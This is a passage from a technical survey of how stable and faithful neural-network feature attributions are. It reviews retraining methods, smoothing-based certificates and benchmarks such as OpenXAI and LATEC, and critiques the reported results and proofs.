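| Ordinary | not reported | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Smooth surface regularisation | 81.2% | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Adversarial | 82.9% | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| IG-NORM | 49.5% | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Regularisation reduced the cosine distance for all three methods. The plain gradient was more stable on the regularised network than SmoothGrad was on the ordinary one. Smaller scores can't explain this, because cosine distance ignores vector length. IG-NORM reduced the distance much further, but its network misclassified half of its training images.

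The paper claims that regularisation causes no significant loss of accuracy. The reported figures don't establish this, because they omit the ordinary network's accuracy and come from training images rather than test images. Among the regularised networks, accuracy fell as the penalty grew. After 25 rounds of training, it was 81 per cent with a penalty weight of 0.3 and 62 per cent with 0.9. The larger weight did not reliably increase robustness.

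The comparison also puts adversarial training at a disadvantage, because the network was trained to resist only changes of total length 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is less than one brightness level in one pixel. The paper acknowledges that adversarial training does much better when pixels run from 0 to 1. On ImageNet, where adversarial training allowed changes of 8 levels per pixel, the distance for the plain gradient was 0.32 on the adversarially trained network, compared with 0.93 on an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.47 for SmoothGrad on the same ResNet-50.

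For users who can't retrain, the paper offers Uniform Gradient, which averages gradients over uniform instead of Gaussian noise. On ImageNet it reduced the distance to 0.41, slightly better than SmoothGrad. On CIFAR-10, under the attack on the top pixels, it scored 2.94 out of 3 for keeping those pixels in place, but its rank correlation was the same as the raw gradient's. Like SmoothGrad, it explains the original network using the gradient of an averaged one, so smoothing's effects on gradient distance and infidelity apply here too. The paper reports no faithfulness scores for this method or for the regularised networks.

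### Keeping the same features at the top

Two heatmaps can be close in Euclidean distance and still have different features at the top. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, therefore train for a stable ranking, with a method called R2ET that *Robust Ranking Explanations* (2023) had presented in an earlier form. Number the features by their scores at $x$, so that the first $k$ are the ones a user sees. R2ET minimises

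$$\ell-\lambda_1\sum_{i\le k}\sum_{j>k}(\phi_i-\phi_j)+\lambda_2\|\nabla^2f\|.$$

The second term rewards a wide gap between the top $k$ scores and the rest, and the third penalises curvature. Both matter because a gap can only close as fast as the two scores change relative to each other. No change of the input shorter than

$$\min_{i\le k<j}\;\frac{\phi_i(x)-\phi_j(x)}{\max_{y}\|\nabla\phi_i(y)-\nabla\phi_j(y)\|}$$

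can move a feature out of the top $k$. If two features score 0.7 and 0.5 and their gap shrinks at a rate of at most 4, an attacker has to move the input by at least 0.05 to swap them. Doubling the network's output would double the gap and the rate alike and leave this distance unchanged. The gap reward can therefore grow without giving any protection, unless the curvature term or the classification loss holds it back.

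At each training step, R2ET reinforces the feature ranking from the previous step or, when it starts from a trained network, the ranking that network already has. It therefore doesn't require a known correct ranking.

Chen and colleagues attacked the gradients of the trained networks with a search that tries to lower the ranking of the top features without changing the prediction. The table shows the percentage of the top $k$ features that stayed in the top $k$ after the attack, with $k=8$ for the three tabular datasets and $k=50$ for the others. The MNIST networks compare pairs of digits, and the ADHD networks compare pairs of brain scans represented as graphs.

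| Training | Adult | Bank | COMPAS | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ADHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6 | 83.0 | 84.2 | 59.0 | 66.5 | 45.5 |
| Softplus units | 97.4 | 95.4 | 99.5 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 42.5 |
| Curvature penalty alone | 87.1 | 78.4 | 82.6 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 58.2 |
| R2ET, gap reward alone | 97.5 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 82.8 | 67.3 | 60.7 |
| R2ET, both terms | 92.1 | 80.4 | 92.0 | 85.7 | 75.0 | 71.6 |

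(COMPAS has only 16 features here, so two unrelated rankings would share half of their top 8.)

Some version of R2ET does well on almost every dataset, but which version does well varies. The version with both terms did worse than softplus units on all three tabular datasets, and worse than ordinary training on Bank. On MNIST, the curvature penalty alone gave nearly the same result as both terms. The two terms together clearly beat everything else in the table only on ADHD. Chen and colleagues recommend the gap reward alone for data with few features and both terms for data with many. This advice is sensible, but it is based on these same results, so they can't be used to test it. They also tested smooth surface regularisation on the tabular data, where it helped on Adult (91.2) but did worse than ordinary training on Bank (76.3) and COMPAS (82.1).

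This study is strongest in its treatment of accuracy. Chen and colleagues compared networks with nearly equal AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. They reported a network only if its AUC was within 0.02 of the ordinary network's on the two brain-scan datasets and within 0.01 on the others, with one flagged exception that didn't involve R2ET. Retraining can therefore make attributions considerably more stable, at least against this attack, with almost no loss of accuracy.

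The stability doesn't always carry over to other attribution methods. Chen and colleagues write that R2ET and its variants have the highest overlap whichever attribution method is used. But for Integrated Gradients on Adult, they report an overlap of 71.8 per cent for the ordinary network and between 54.0 and 57.3 per cent for the four versions of R2ET. For SmoothGrad on the same dataset, overlap did improve, from 94.0 per cent to as much as 99.3 per cent.

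They also asked what makes an individual explanation hard to attack. On COMPAS, the number of attack steps before the first swap had a correlation of 0.89 with the gap between attribution scores, averaged between the original and the attacked input, and of only 0.06 with the size of the second derivatives. Evidently, the ranking at an input with low curvature can still be easy to change if the scores are close together. The first correlation is partly built in, though, because the attack itself supplies the inputs over which they average the gap. It drops to 0.31 when they use random neighbours instead.

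Chen and colleagues measure faithfulness with three removal scores: the change in output when only the top features remain, the smallest share of top features whose removal flips the prediction, and comprehensiveness. Based on these scores, they describe R2ET's explanations as faithful. All three scores test the explanation against the retrained network that produced it.

### Adversarial training with smoothed feature maps

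Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, looked at what adversarial training does to several properties at once. They trained networks on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 and Imagenette in three ways: ordinarily, adversarially, and adversarially with an extra smoothing block after the first layer or group of layers. The block takes the feature maps $A$, blurs each one with a 3 by 3 filter, recombines them with learned weights and adds the result to the original:

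$$A+\mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}(\mathcal G_\sigma(A)).$$

The blur is meant to reduce rapid variation inside the network that would otherwise reach the gradient. The block adds the blurred maps to $A$ instead of replacing $A$ with them, so the fine detail still gets through but makes up a smaller share of the output.

Adversarial training made the attributions sparser on every dataset. The Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels have equal scores and close to 1 if one pixel has the entire score, rose from 0.49 to 0.68 for the gradient on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.51 to 0.53 on Imagenette. The maps also changed less when Bhusal and colleagues added noise to the image, and the smoothing block reduced the change further, but their relative output stability got worse. Each cell in the table lists ordinary training, adversarial training and adversarial training with smoothing, in that order.

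| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Relative output stability, gradient (lower is better) | Relative output stability, Integrated Gradients | Removal score, gradient (higher is better) | Removal score, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9 / 79.9 / 80.3 | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 | 7.26 / 9.19 / 8.56 | 0.22 / 0.21 / 0.23 | 0.32 / 0.31 / 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9 / 80.5 / 80.8 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 | 4.25 / 4.48 / 4.36 | 0.20 / 0.23 / 0.24 | 0.42 / 0.49 / 0.49 |
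| Imagenette | 96.3 / 70.8 / 66.6 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 | 5.56 / 5.60 / 5.57 | 0.13 / 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.33 / 0.40 / 0.38 |

Smoothing recovered between a third and four fifths of the lost stability in five of the six comparisons, but almost none in the sixth, the gradient on CIFAR-10. The smoothed networks remained less stable than the ordinary ones in all six. The two adversarial networks have about the same removal scores, with smoothing scoring better for the gradient and the same or slightly worse for Integrated Gradients.

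Bhusal and colleagues interpret the loss of relative output stability as explanations that fluctuate while the output hardly changes. But the loss may partly reflect how the score is calculated. Adversarial training is meant to make the output change less, and a smaller output change raises the score, which indicates lower stability. Halving a network's outputs doubles the score without changing the predictions or the look of the heatmaps. Sparser maps also raise the score, because a pixel's rise from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as a rise from 1 to 2. Reporting the changes in attribution and output separately would show how much of the loss comes from less stable attributions. Tan and Tian's claim that robust models have robust explanations is consistent with the noise test here but not with this score, and that inconsistency may be due more to the score than to a fault in the claim.

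It is also unclear how much of the recovery is due to smoothing. Bhusal and colleagues tried replacing the Gaussian filter with one that takes the mean of each 3 by 3 window. By their formula, the Gaussian has a standard deviation of about 34 pixels on Imagenette, so it is flat over three pixels and the two filters are practically the same. Yet the gradient's relative output stability was 2.77 with one and 2.52 with the other, a larger difference than the 0.14 between adversarial and ordinary training. On Fashion-MNIST the filters are nearly as alike, but for Integrated Gradients the Gaussian version scored 8.56 and the mean version 10.18, on either side of the 9.19 without any filter. The most likely cause is chance variation between training runs, which the study doesn't report. The CIFAR-10 results with the block in other positions are consistent with this, since networks with it after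 the second or third group of layers did marginally worse than those without it.

The drop in accuracy is too large to be chance. On Imagenette the error rate rose from 3.7 to 33.4 per cent. The attribution scores don't reflect this, because Bhusal and colleagues computed them on 1000 test images that all three networks classified correctly.

### Faithful to a different network

Attacks can easily change the gradient of $x_1+0.01\sin(200x_2)$, the function from an earlier example. Suppose that training with a curvature penalty replaces this function with $x_1$. No output changes by more than 0.01, and the gradient is now $(1,0)$ everywhere, which is perfectly robust and perfectly faithful to the new function. But the old function's gradient at the origin is $(1,2)$, so as an explanation of the old function, the new gradient has a gradient distance of 2 there.

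SmoothGrad involves the same exchange, because it is the exact gradient of the averaged model. The same SmoothGrad scores have a positive gradient distance if the original model makes the predictions, and a gradient distance of zero if the averaged model makes them, as in certified smoothing of a classifier.

So attributions can be both robust and faithful, even by the strict standard of gradient distance, if one is free to choose the model. The loss of accuracy varies widely. On CIFAR-10, R2ET with both terms raised the overlap of the top pixels from 66.5 to 75.0 per cent while AUC fell by at most 0.01, whereas the adversarial training of Bhusal and colleagues lowered accuracy by ten percentage points. The two studies used different networks and measures, but the gap is plausible because adversarial training also has to protect the predictions, and R2ET has to protect only the explanations.

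A developer who has not yet released a network can weigh that trade-off and choose the version with more stable attributions. An auditor who has to explain why a bank's existing network refused a loan last year can't substitute a retrained one, because it didn't make that decision. The auditor could still use the retrained network's gradient as an attribution of the original network's prediction, and it may be a good one. Measuring its infidelity against the original network's outputs would show how good, but these studies compute all their faithfulness scores on the retrained network.

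## Stability guarantees computed for individual explanations

The retraining experiments tested attributions against particular attacks, so a better search might still find a small change to the input that alters the attribution map. A certificate is a proof that no change to a given input, up to a stated size, alters the explanation in a stated way. Most certificates for attributions rely on randomised smoothing, which researchers first developed to protect classifiers' predictions.

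### From noisy copies to a safe radius

Take a yes-or-no question about an image $x$, such as whether a certain pixel is in the top half of the attribution scores.

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to $x$ many times, and answer the question for each noisy copy.
2. Take the majority answer, and let $p$ be the probability that a noisy copy gives it.
3. If $p$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$ of at least one half, the majority answer is the same for every input within the distance $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$ of $x$.

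Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.75)=0.674$. Moving the input by $\delta$ shifts every noisy copy by $\delta$. The majority shrinks most if a flat boundary, perpendicular to the shift, separates the copies that give a yes from those that give a no. In this worst case, $p$ falls from $\Phi(z)$ to $\Phi(z-\|\delta\|/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|<\sigma z$, so the radius is $\sigma z$. The derivation requires no assumptions about the network or the attribution method.

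In practice $p$ must be estimated from a sample, so the guarantee holds only at a chosen confidence level. With 100 noisy copies and $\tau=0.75$, at least 89 must agree to keep the risk of a false certificate for one pixel below 0.1 per cent. The simplest way to keep the risk of *any* false certificate among an image's 50,176 pixels below 0.1 per cent is to divide the permitted risk by the number of pixels, which raises the minimum to 96 copies.

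The order of two pixels' averages can also be certified. Let $p_i$ be the share of noisy copies in which pixel $i$ is in the top group. By the same argument, pixel $i$ keeps a higher average than pixel $j$ for all shifts shorter than $\tfrac\sigma2\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_i)-\Phi^{-1}(p_j)\big)$. If the shares are 0.9 and 0.3 and $\sigma=0.15$, this bound is 0.135.

*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) found that its certificates guaranteed nothing for two versions of SmoothGrad that keep the sizes of the gradients. It therefore proposed Sparsified SmoothGrad, which keeps only the highest-scoring pixels of each noisy map before averaging, and obtained useful guarantees on ImageNet. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy*, replace each score with a value based only on its rank. They certify the minimum share of the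 top $k$ pixels that stays in the top $k$, and report a tighter bound than for Sparsified SmoothGrad. Their guarantee also covers other ways of measuring the size of an input change, including a limit on the change to each pixel.

Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, certify the direction of an attribution $h$ averaged over points drawn uniformly from a ball around the input. When the input moves, the old and new balls overlap, and only the parts outside the overlap can change the average. If this limits the change to length $A$, they conclude that the cosine between the old and new averages is at least $\|h\|/\sqrt{\|h\|^2+A^2}$.

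That formula is too optimistic because it treats a change perpendicular to $h$ as the worst case. Suppose a model with one feature rises with slope 1 up to $x=0$, stays flat until $x=1$ and then falls with slope −1. With a ball of radius 1, the averaged gradient is ½ at $x=0$ and −½ at $x=1$, so the cosine between them is −1, but the formula gives a lower bound of 0.45. A correct bound is $\sqrt{1-A^2/\|h\|^2}$, which gives no guarantee once $A$ reaches $\|h\|$.

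### Pixels that stay among the most important

A single similarity score for a whole map doesn't show which parts are stable, so Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) certify each pixel separately in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*. They mark the top $K$ per cent of pixels in each noisy map as important and the rest as unimportant, then apply the three steps to every pixel. The result for each pixel is certified important, certified unimportant or undecided.

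The theorem they use comes from work on image segmentation, and their statement of it is slightly too strong. The valid guarantee is that a certified pixel never switches between important and unimportant at a nearby image. The pixel can still become undecided there, because $p$ may fall from 0.76 to just above one half. Their version wrongly implies that repeating the procedure at the nearby image gives the same result for every certified pixel.

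With $\sigma=0.15$ and $\tau=0.75$, the certified radius is 0.10. If colour values run from 0 to 1, this is enough to change about 650 of the image's 150,528 colour values by one brightness level out of 255. The attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues can move an image about 120 times as far. Anani and colleagues also tested radii of 0.17 and 0.22, which need more noise, and most methods then had fewer certified pixels. These certificates therefore do not cover the published attacks at their usual strength.

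The study covers 12 attribution methods and five ImageNet networks, using 100 images that two of the networks had classified with high confidence. The number of certified pixels depended heavily on the method and the layer at which it computed its scores. At the input pixels of a ResNet-18, RISE, which averages outputs over random masks, had the most certified pixels. LRP, which passes the output back through the layers by fixed rules, came second. The other methods that send signals back to the input, including Integrated Gradients, had almost none. Every method had more certified pixels at the last convolutional layer, whose coarse maps react less to noise.

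The share of certified pixels can be misleading when $K$ is small. Suppose a method ranks the pixels at random on every noisy copy. With $K=10$, each pixel falls outside the top group 90 per cent of the time, which is above the 75 per cent threshold. Given enough copies, the procedure would certify every pixel as unimportant, giving the method a perfect score even though its rankings are meaningless. The share of pixels certified as *important* doesn't have this problem.

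Sample size also limits the results. When Anani and colleagues raised $\tau$ to 0.95, the share of certified pixels dropped to zero for all methods. This was unavoidable with 100 copies, because even if all 100 agree, the chance of that result at a true $p$ of 0.95 is 0.6 per cent, more than the permitted 0.1 per cent. Certifying a pixel at this threshold takes at least 135 copies.

### Adding features without changing the prediction

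*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) certifies a different property, stability. It treats an explanation as a set of selected features, such as the quarter of the image with the highest SHAP scores. In one of its examples, a vision transformer labels a photograph a goldfish with 99 per cent confidence, and with 96 per cent when given only the selected quarter. Adding one more patch to that quarter changes the label to axolotl.

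An explanation is incrementally stable with radius $r$ if adding up to $r$ features to the selected ones never changes the class that the model predicts. This property is closer to a removal score, since it concerns whether the selected features are enough by themselves to support the prediction. It is not a form of robustness, because the explanation is not recomputed.

To get a guarantee, Xue and colleagues smooth the classifier with random masks instead of Gaussian noise. Each mask keeps a feature with probability $\lambda$ and sets it to zero otherwise, and the smoothed classifier averages the class probabilities over the masks. An added feature can make a difference only in the masks that keep it, so it changes each class probability by at most $\lambda$. The gap between the two most probable classes therefore shrinks by at most $2\lambda$ per added feature, which gives

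$$r=\frac{\text{probability of the top class}-\text{probability of the runner-up}}{2\lambda}.$$

This severely limits the radius. Xue and colleagues divide each image into 64 patches of 28 by 28 pixels. The table gives the largest radius the formula allows and the average number of patches the underlying network receives.

| λ | Largest possible radius | Patches seen, whole image | Patches seen, explanation of 16 patches |
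|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 32 | 8 |
| 1/4 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 1/8 | 4 | 8 | 2 |

The guarantee reaches these limits only when the gap is exactly 1. A gap of 0.9 with $\lambda=1/8$ gives a radius of 3.6, so the guarantee covers three patches, or 5 per cent of the image.

The guarantee from Xue and colleagues has no sampling error because they can compute the average exactly, using a fixed list of 64 masks. A fixed list is enough because the proof requires each feature to be present in a share $\lambda$ of the masks, but doesn't require the features to be independent of one another.

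Accuracy falls as $\lambda$ decreases, because the network receives less of each image. Xue and colleagues describe the loss as small, but it was especially pronounced for ResNet-50. The vision transformer and the language model RoBERTa tolerated the missing features better. The certificates also appear to be very conservative. When Xue and colleagues searched 250 images for harmful additions, the explanations often remained stable with up to half of the features added.

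They also certify decremental stability, meaning that removing up to $r$ unselected features from the full image doesn't change the prediction. The radius comes from the same formula, applied to the class probabilities for the full image, so it doesn't depend on the explanation. The proof also holds when the removed features are selected ones. A certified radius of 3 therefore means that removing any three patches, selected or not, doesn't change the predicted class. More generally, removing $k$ features from a smoothed classifier's input lowers the probability of the class by at most $k\lambda$. Strong smoothing therefore limits how high *any* attribution can score on comprehensiveness, a removal score that is higher when the probability drops more.

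### Guarantees for most additions

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, replace the demand that no addition changes the prediction with a count of how many do. Their stability rate at radius $r$ is the probability that the predicted class stays the same when one adds a set of at most $r$ features, chosen uniformly from all such sets. They estimate it by trying random additions. If

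$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2},$$

the estimate from $N$ samples is within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability at least $1-\delta$. They use $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, so 150 samples give the rate to within ten percentage points with 90 per cent confidence. The number doesn't depend on the size of the image or the network.

This method needs no smoothing, so it certifies the original classifier without reducing its accuracy. It also gives informative results for much larger radii. The guarantees from multiplicative smoothing extend only to a radius of $1/(2\lambda)$, whereas Jin and colleagues report stability rates for additions of up to 100 of the 196 patches in each image.

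The larger radii are possible because the guarantee is weaker. A stability rate of 0.95 allows up to one in twenty additions to change the prediction, and an attacker needs only one. Jin and colleagues also certify what they call hard stability if no sampled addition changes the prediction. With 150 samples, this shows with 90 per cent confidence that at most 1.5 per cent of additions change the prediction. If the explanation contains 49 of the 196 patches and exactly one of the other 147 changes the prediction, 150 samples at radius 1 miss that patch 36 per cent of the time, and the explanation still gets the certificate. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are statistical and may not be enough against an adversary.

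The stability rate at radius 100 is also weak evidence of stability when 100 patches are added. It is computed from sets drawn uniformly from all sets of up to 100 patches. There are far more ways to choose 74 patches out of 147 than to choose 100, so these sets usually have about 74 patches and rarely more than 90. Jin and colleagues mention an alternative that fixes the exact number of added features, which would avoid this problem.

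On 2000 ImageNet photographs, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than the gradient-based methods, and all of them beat a random selection. The methods were harder to tell apart for RoBERTa. Stability is measured against the model's prediction from the selected patches alone, so an explanation can have a high rate without reproducing the original prediction. For example, if the model predicts "turtle" from the full photograph but "coral reef" from the selected patches, the explanation still counts as stable if the model keeps predicting "coral reef" after most additions of other patches.

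Jin and colleagues found that mild smoothing with random masks ($\lambda \geq 1/2$) generally raised the stability rate while mostly preserving accuracy. To explain this, they offer a theorem showing that smoothing multiplies the gap between 1 and a lower bound on the stability rate by $\lambda$.

The proof has a gap because its bound omits interactions between the added features and those already selected. Suppose the output is 1 only when features 1 and 2 are both present, and the explanation contains only feature 1. Adding feature 2 changes the output, but the bound puts the probability of any change at zero. Including the omitted interactions repairs the proof and keeps the factor $\lambda$.

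A second problem is that the theorem treats the distance to the decision boundary as fixed, but smoothing can shrink that distance too. For example, if the difference between two classes' scores is a weighted sum of the features present, random masking multiplies every such difference by $\lambda$. This changes neither the predictions nor the stability rate. The case for mild smoothing therefore depends on the experiments.

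### What a certified explanation explains

A stability certificate can apply to the original network, a smoothed version of it, or a smoothed version of the attribution. Multiplicative smoothing certifies a smoothed classifier, and Xue and colleagues also fine-tuned the underlying networks on masked images. Unless the smoothed classifier makes the decisions, the certificate applies to a different model from the one in use, as does the gradient of a retrained network.

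The pixel certificates smooth the attribution and leave the classifier unchanged. The certified map is a majority vote over the maps for noisy copies of the image, so it can differ from the map for the original image. In either case, a stable explanation may not be faithful to the original network, so one has to measure its faithfulness separately.

At the last layer of the ResNet-18, the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation had the highest shares of certified pixels, but those pixels located the right object only about as well as chance. Anani and colleagues tested this by putting four images of different classes in a two-by-two grid and counting how many of the pixels certified as important for one class lay in that class's image. The two methods produced nearly constant grid patterns, which Anani and colleagues attribute to the network's pooling layers. A pattern that hardly depends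 on the image is easy to certify, for the same reason that a constant attribution is perfectly robust. RISE, LRP and occlusion placed nearly all of their certified pixels in the correct image when $K$ was 10.

Anani and colleagues also measured faithfulness to the original network with a removal score. They set the pixels certified as important to zero, starting with the smallest $K$, and recorded the network's confidence in the original class. For maps computed at the input, confidence dropped most steeply with RISE and LRP. But these two methods also certified the most pixels, which left more to remove, so the score partly measures robustness again. Removing the same number of pixels for every method would be a fairer test. At the last layer, the nearly constant maps of the gradient and Guided Backpropagation also caused steep drops, probably because zeroing pixels in a grid pattern disrupts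 the network regardless of where the object is.

These comparisons are between certified maps of different methods. Measuring how much certification reduces faithfulness would require comparing each certified map with the ordinary map of the same method. Wang and Kong come closest to this, with a similar grid test on 5000 ImageNet examples. Integrated Gradients scored 0.402 without smoothing, 0.409 with uniform noise and 0.411 with Gaussian noise. Smoothing hardly changed how well the attribution located the right image, but the test doesn't measure how well the attribution scores predict the network's output.

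## Benchmarks that rank attribution methods on both properties

A benchmark runs many attribution methods on the same models and inputs and scores each method for faithfulness and robustness. In the published tables, the most robust methods are among the least faithful for some kinds of data, as one might expect if the two properties compete, but among the most faithful for others.

### OpenXAI and tabular data

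*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) compared six attribution methods and a random attribution on seven real datasets and one synthetic dataset. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 ReLU units, then explained the predictions for up to 1000 test cases.

For the neural networks, they measured faithfulness by adding noise to the features with the highest scores and recording how much the predicted probability changed. A larger change means a more faithful attribution. One of their robustness scores is relative input stability, which divides the relative change of the attribution by the relative change of the input. Lower values are better. They report the score's logarithm, so a difference of 1 means a factor of about 2.7. The table shows the results for the neural networks on COMPAS and on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset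 about financial distress.

| Method | COMPAS, faithfulness | COMPAS, relative input stability | Credit, faithfulness | Credit, relative input stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.035 | 13.11 | 0.026 | 11.47 |
| Gradient | 0.090 | 4.68 | 0.102 | 4.44 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.090 | 3.59 | 0.102 | 3.63 |
| Gradient × input | 0.068 | 4.99 | 0.063 | 4.59 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.090 | 17.33 | 0.102 | 10.35 |
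| LIME | 0.090 | 15.23 | 0.101 | 9.77 |
| SHAP | 0.072 | 10.55 | 0.053 | 9.94 |

The gradient and Integrated Gradients do well on both faithfulness and stability. SmoothGrad and LIME are just as faithful but look extremely unstable, and on COMPAS they score worse than random attributions. It is odd that SmoothGrad is so much less stable than the gradient it averages.

In a logistic regression, the gradient of the probability is always a positive multiple of the coefficient vector. SmoothGrad averages such gradients, so its scores can change in overall size but not relative to one another. On German Credit, it therefore ranked the features in the same order as the coefficients for every test case. Yet its relative input stability, on a natural-log scale, was 8.87, compared with −0.01 for the gradient, a ratio of about 7000.

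The exact SmoothGrad average can't change faster than nearby gradients do on average, so the excess is almost certainly sampling error. OpenXAI creates neighbours by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to features that run from 0 to 1, which is a change of 0.002 per cent for a feature with the value 0.5. If two SmoothGrad runs with 500 noisy copies each differ by 1 per cent through sampling alone, the ratio is already 500, regardless of the model. LIME and SHAP also rely on samples and score badly for stability on all eight datasets.

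A few extreme cases can also dominate the averages. For the neural network on the synthetic data, SmoothGrad scored 31.27 with a standard error of 1.00. On a log scale, that is the standard error to expect if a single test case supplied nearly the whole average. The score divides by the length of the attribution, which can be close to zero when the network is very confident.

SHAP's low faithfulness has a different explanation, at least for the logistic regressions, where Agarwal and colleagues treat the coefficients as the correct answer. SHAP gives contributions instead, so it fails a test of something it isn't designed to measure. Integrated Gradients would fail too, but OpenXAI runs it without multiplying by the input, and it gets a perfect score. Sarpong and Commey point out a similar problem with using completeness to test faithfulness, since methods whose scores add up by construction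 pass trivially.

### LATEC: images, volumes and point clouds

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, built a larger benchmark called LATEC. It covers 17 methods and 20 scores, of which eleven measure faithfulness, six robustness and three complexity. It uses three datasets each of images (photographs, retinal scans and satellite images), three-dimensional medical volumes, and point clouds, which represent an object by points on its surface. It pairs each dataset with two convolutional or similar networks and one transformer.

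Klein and colleagues combined the results from all datasets and networks, then ranked the methods on each score. The table gives each method's average rank over the scores for each property, rounded to a whole number, with 1 as the best. They ranked 17 methods for images and 14 for point clouds.

| Method | Images, faithfulness | Images, robustness | Point clouds, faithfulness | Point clouds, robustness |
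|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 11 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Expected Gradients | 6 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| DeepLIFT | 7 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 5 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| LIME | 15 | 15 | 5 | 13 |
| Kernel SHAP | 14 | 15 | 7 | 9 |
| Occlusion | 9 | 9 | 8 | 11 |
| Grad-CAM | average | 7 | not tested | not tested |
| LRP Attention | 8 | 8 | 9 | 3 |

(Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values by a weighted regression, and LRP Attention combines a transformer's attention weights with LRP.)

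On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP rank near the bottom for both robustness and faithfulness, while Expected Gradients does well on both. On point clouds, LIME is the most faithful method and the least robust, and LRP Attention is the most robust but one of the least faithful. The correlation between the methods' average ranks for the two properties, calculated from the full tables, is about 0.7 for images (leaving out Grad-CAM), 0.2 for volumes and −0.7 for point clouds.

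The correlation changes sign mainly because the faithfulness ranks change. LIME has low robustness on all three kinds of data. For images, it has to divide the picture into segments, and Klein and colleagues found that its performance depends strongly on how suitable those segments are. Point clouds have fewer dimensions, and LIME's simple linear fit seems to be good enough for them.

Much of the alignment on images also comes from two extreme methods, LIME and Kernel SHAP, without which the correlation falls from 0.7 to about 0.4. The correlation of 0.2 for volumes is doubtful because three of the faithfulness scores rank all 17 methods identically, mostly in the order the table lists them, which looks more like ties or an error than a finding.

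An average rank can also hide disagreement between scores. For images, Integrated Gradients comes first on both the local Lipschitz constant and max-sensitivity but only 11th or 12th on the three relative stability scores. Those three scores rank the methods almost identically, so half of the average reflects nearly the same ranking. Using only the local Lipschitz constant and max-sensitivity weakens the correlations to about 0.6 for images and −0.5 for point clouds, but their signs stay the same.

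Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients as a starting point because, they say, it consistently ranks among the top methods for both properties. It does so on images and volumes, but on point clouds its average ranks are 8.0 and 7.5, no better than the 7.5 expected from random ranking.

Klein and colleagues ranked only the original methods, without SmoothGrad, because in a side experiment it made attributions less complex but did not substantially improve their faithfulness or robustness. They present this result as contradicting Hooker and colleagues, although plain SmoothGrad did worse than the raw gradient in the latter's experiments.

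### Text classifiers and synonyms

*On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, 2021) tests stability by replacing words with synonyms, because adding a little noise to a word doesn't give another word. It searches for the replacements that most change how the words are ranked by attribution, while limiting both the number of replacements and the change in the model's output. The stability score is the rank correlation between the attributions before and after the replacements, so higher is better.

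The experiments ran BERT (a transformer) and BiLSTM (an older type of network that reads text in order) on 200 film reviews, 200 Yelp reviews and 200 news articles. The table gives stability and comprehensiveness (the drop in output when the top words are removed) on the Yelp reviews.

| Method | BERT, comprehensiveness | BERT, stability | BiLSTM, comprehensiveness | BiLSTM, stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
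| Random | 0.166 | −0.254 | 0.035 | −0.242 |
| Gradient (length) | 0.273 | 0.798 | 0.139 | 0.887 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.417 | 0.793 | 0.780 | 0.849 |
| Occlusion | 0.480 | 0.662 | 0.750 | 0.816 |
| LIME | 0.511 | 0.002 | 0.378 | 0.137 |
| VaPGD | 0.285 | 0.832 | 0.166 | 0.901 |

(A random attribution scores below zero because the search keeps the worst rearrangement it finds.)

For BERT, the table appears to show a clear trade-off, with comprehensiveness rising and stability falling as one moves from the gradient to occlusion to LIME. For the BiLSTM, Integrated Gradients has the highest comprehensiveness and is nearly as stable as the gradient, while LIME has poor stability and only moderate comprehensiveness.

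The choice of faithfulness score matters here too. Yin and colleagues also measured the smallest change to the internal vectors of the top-ranked words that flips the prediction. On this score, VaPGD, a method they introduced, was the most faithful for both networks on all three datasets. It was also the most stable in every case, tying once with Integrated Gradients.

The two faithfulness scores differ in how they reward highlighting words that oppose the prediction. Suppose a model classifies a review as positive even though it contains the word "hate". Removing the word hardly lowers the positive score, so highlighting it adds little to an attribution's comprehensiveness. Changing the word's vector in the right direction might still flip the prediction. The gradient's length is large for any word that the output is sensitive to, whether the word supports or opposes the prediction, so it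 scores much better on the test that changes word vectors.

### Models with a known answer

Nobody knows the correct attribution for a trained network. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses small networks built by hand so that each has one known behaviour, such as one feature cancelling another's effect. It computes the correct scores by setting features to a baseline value, usually zero, which favours methods that also remove features. It then repeats the tests on networks trained to behave in the same way.

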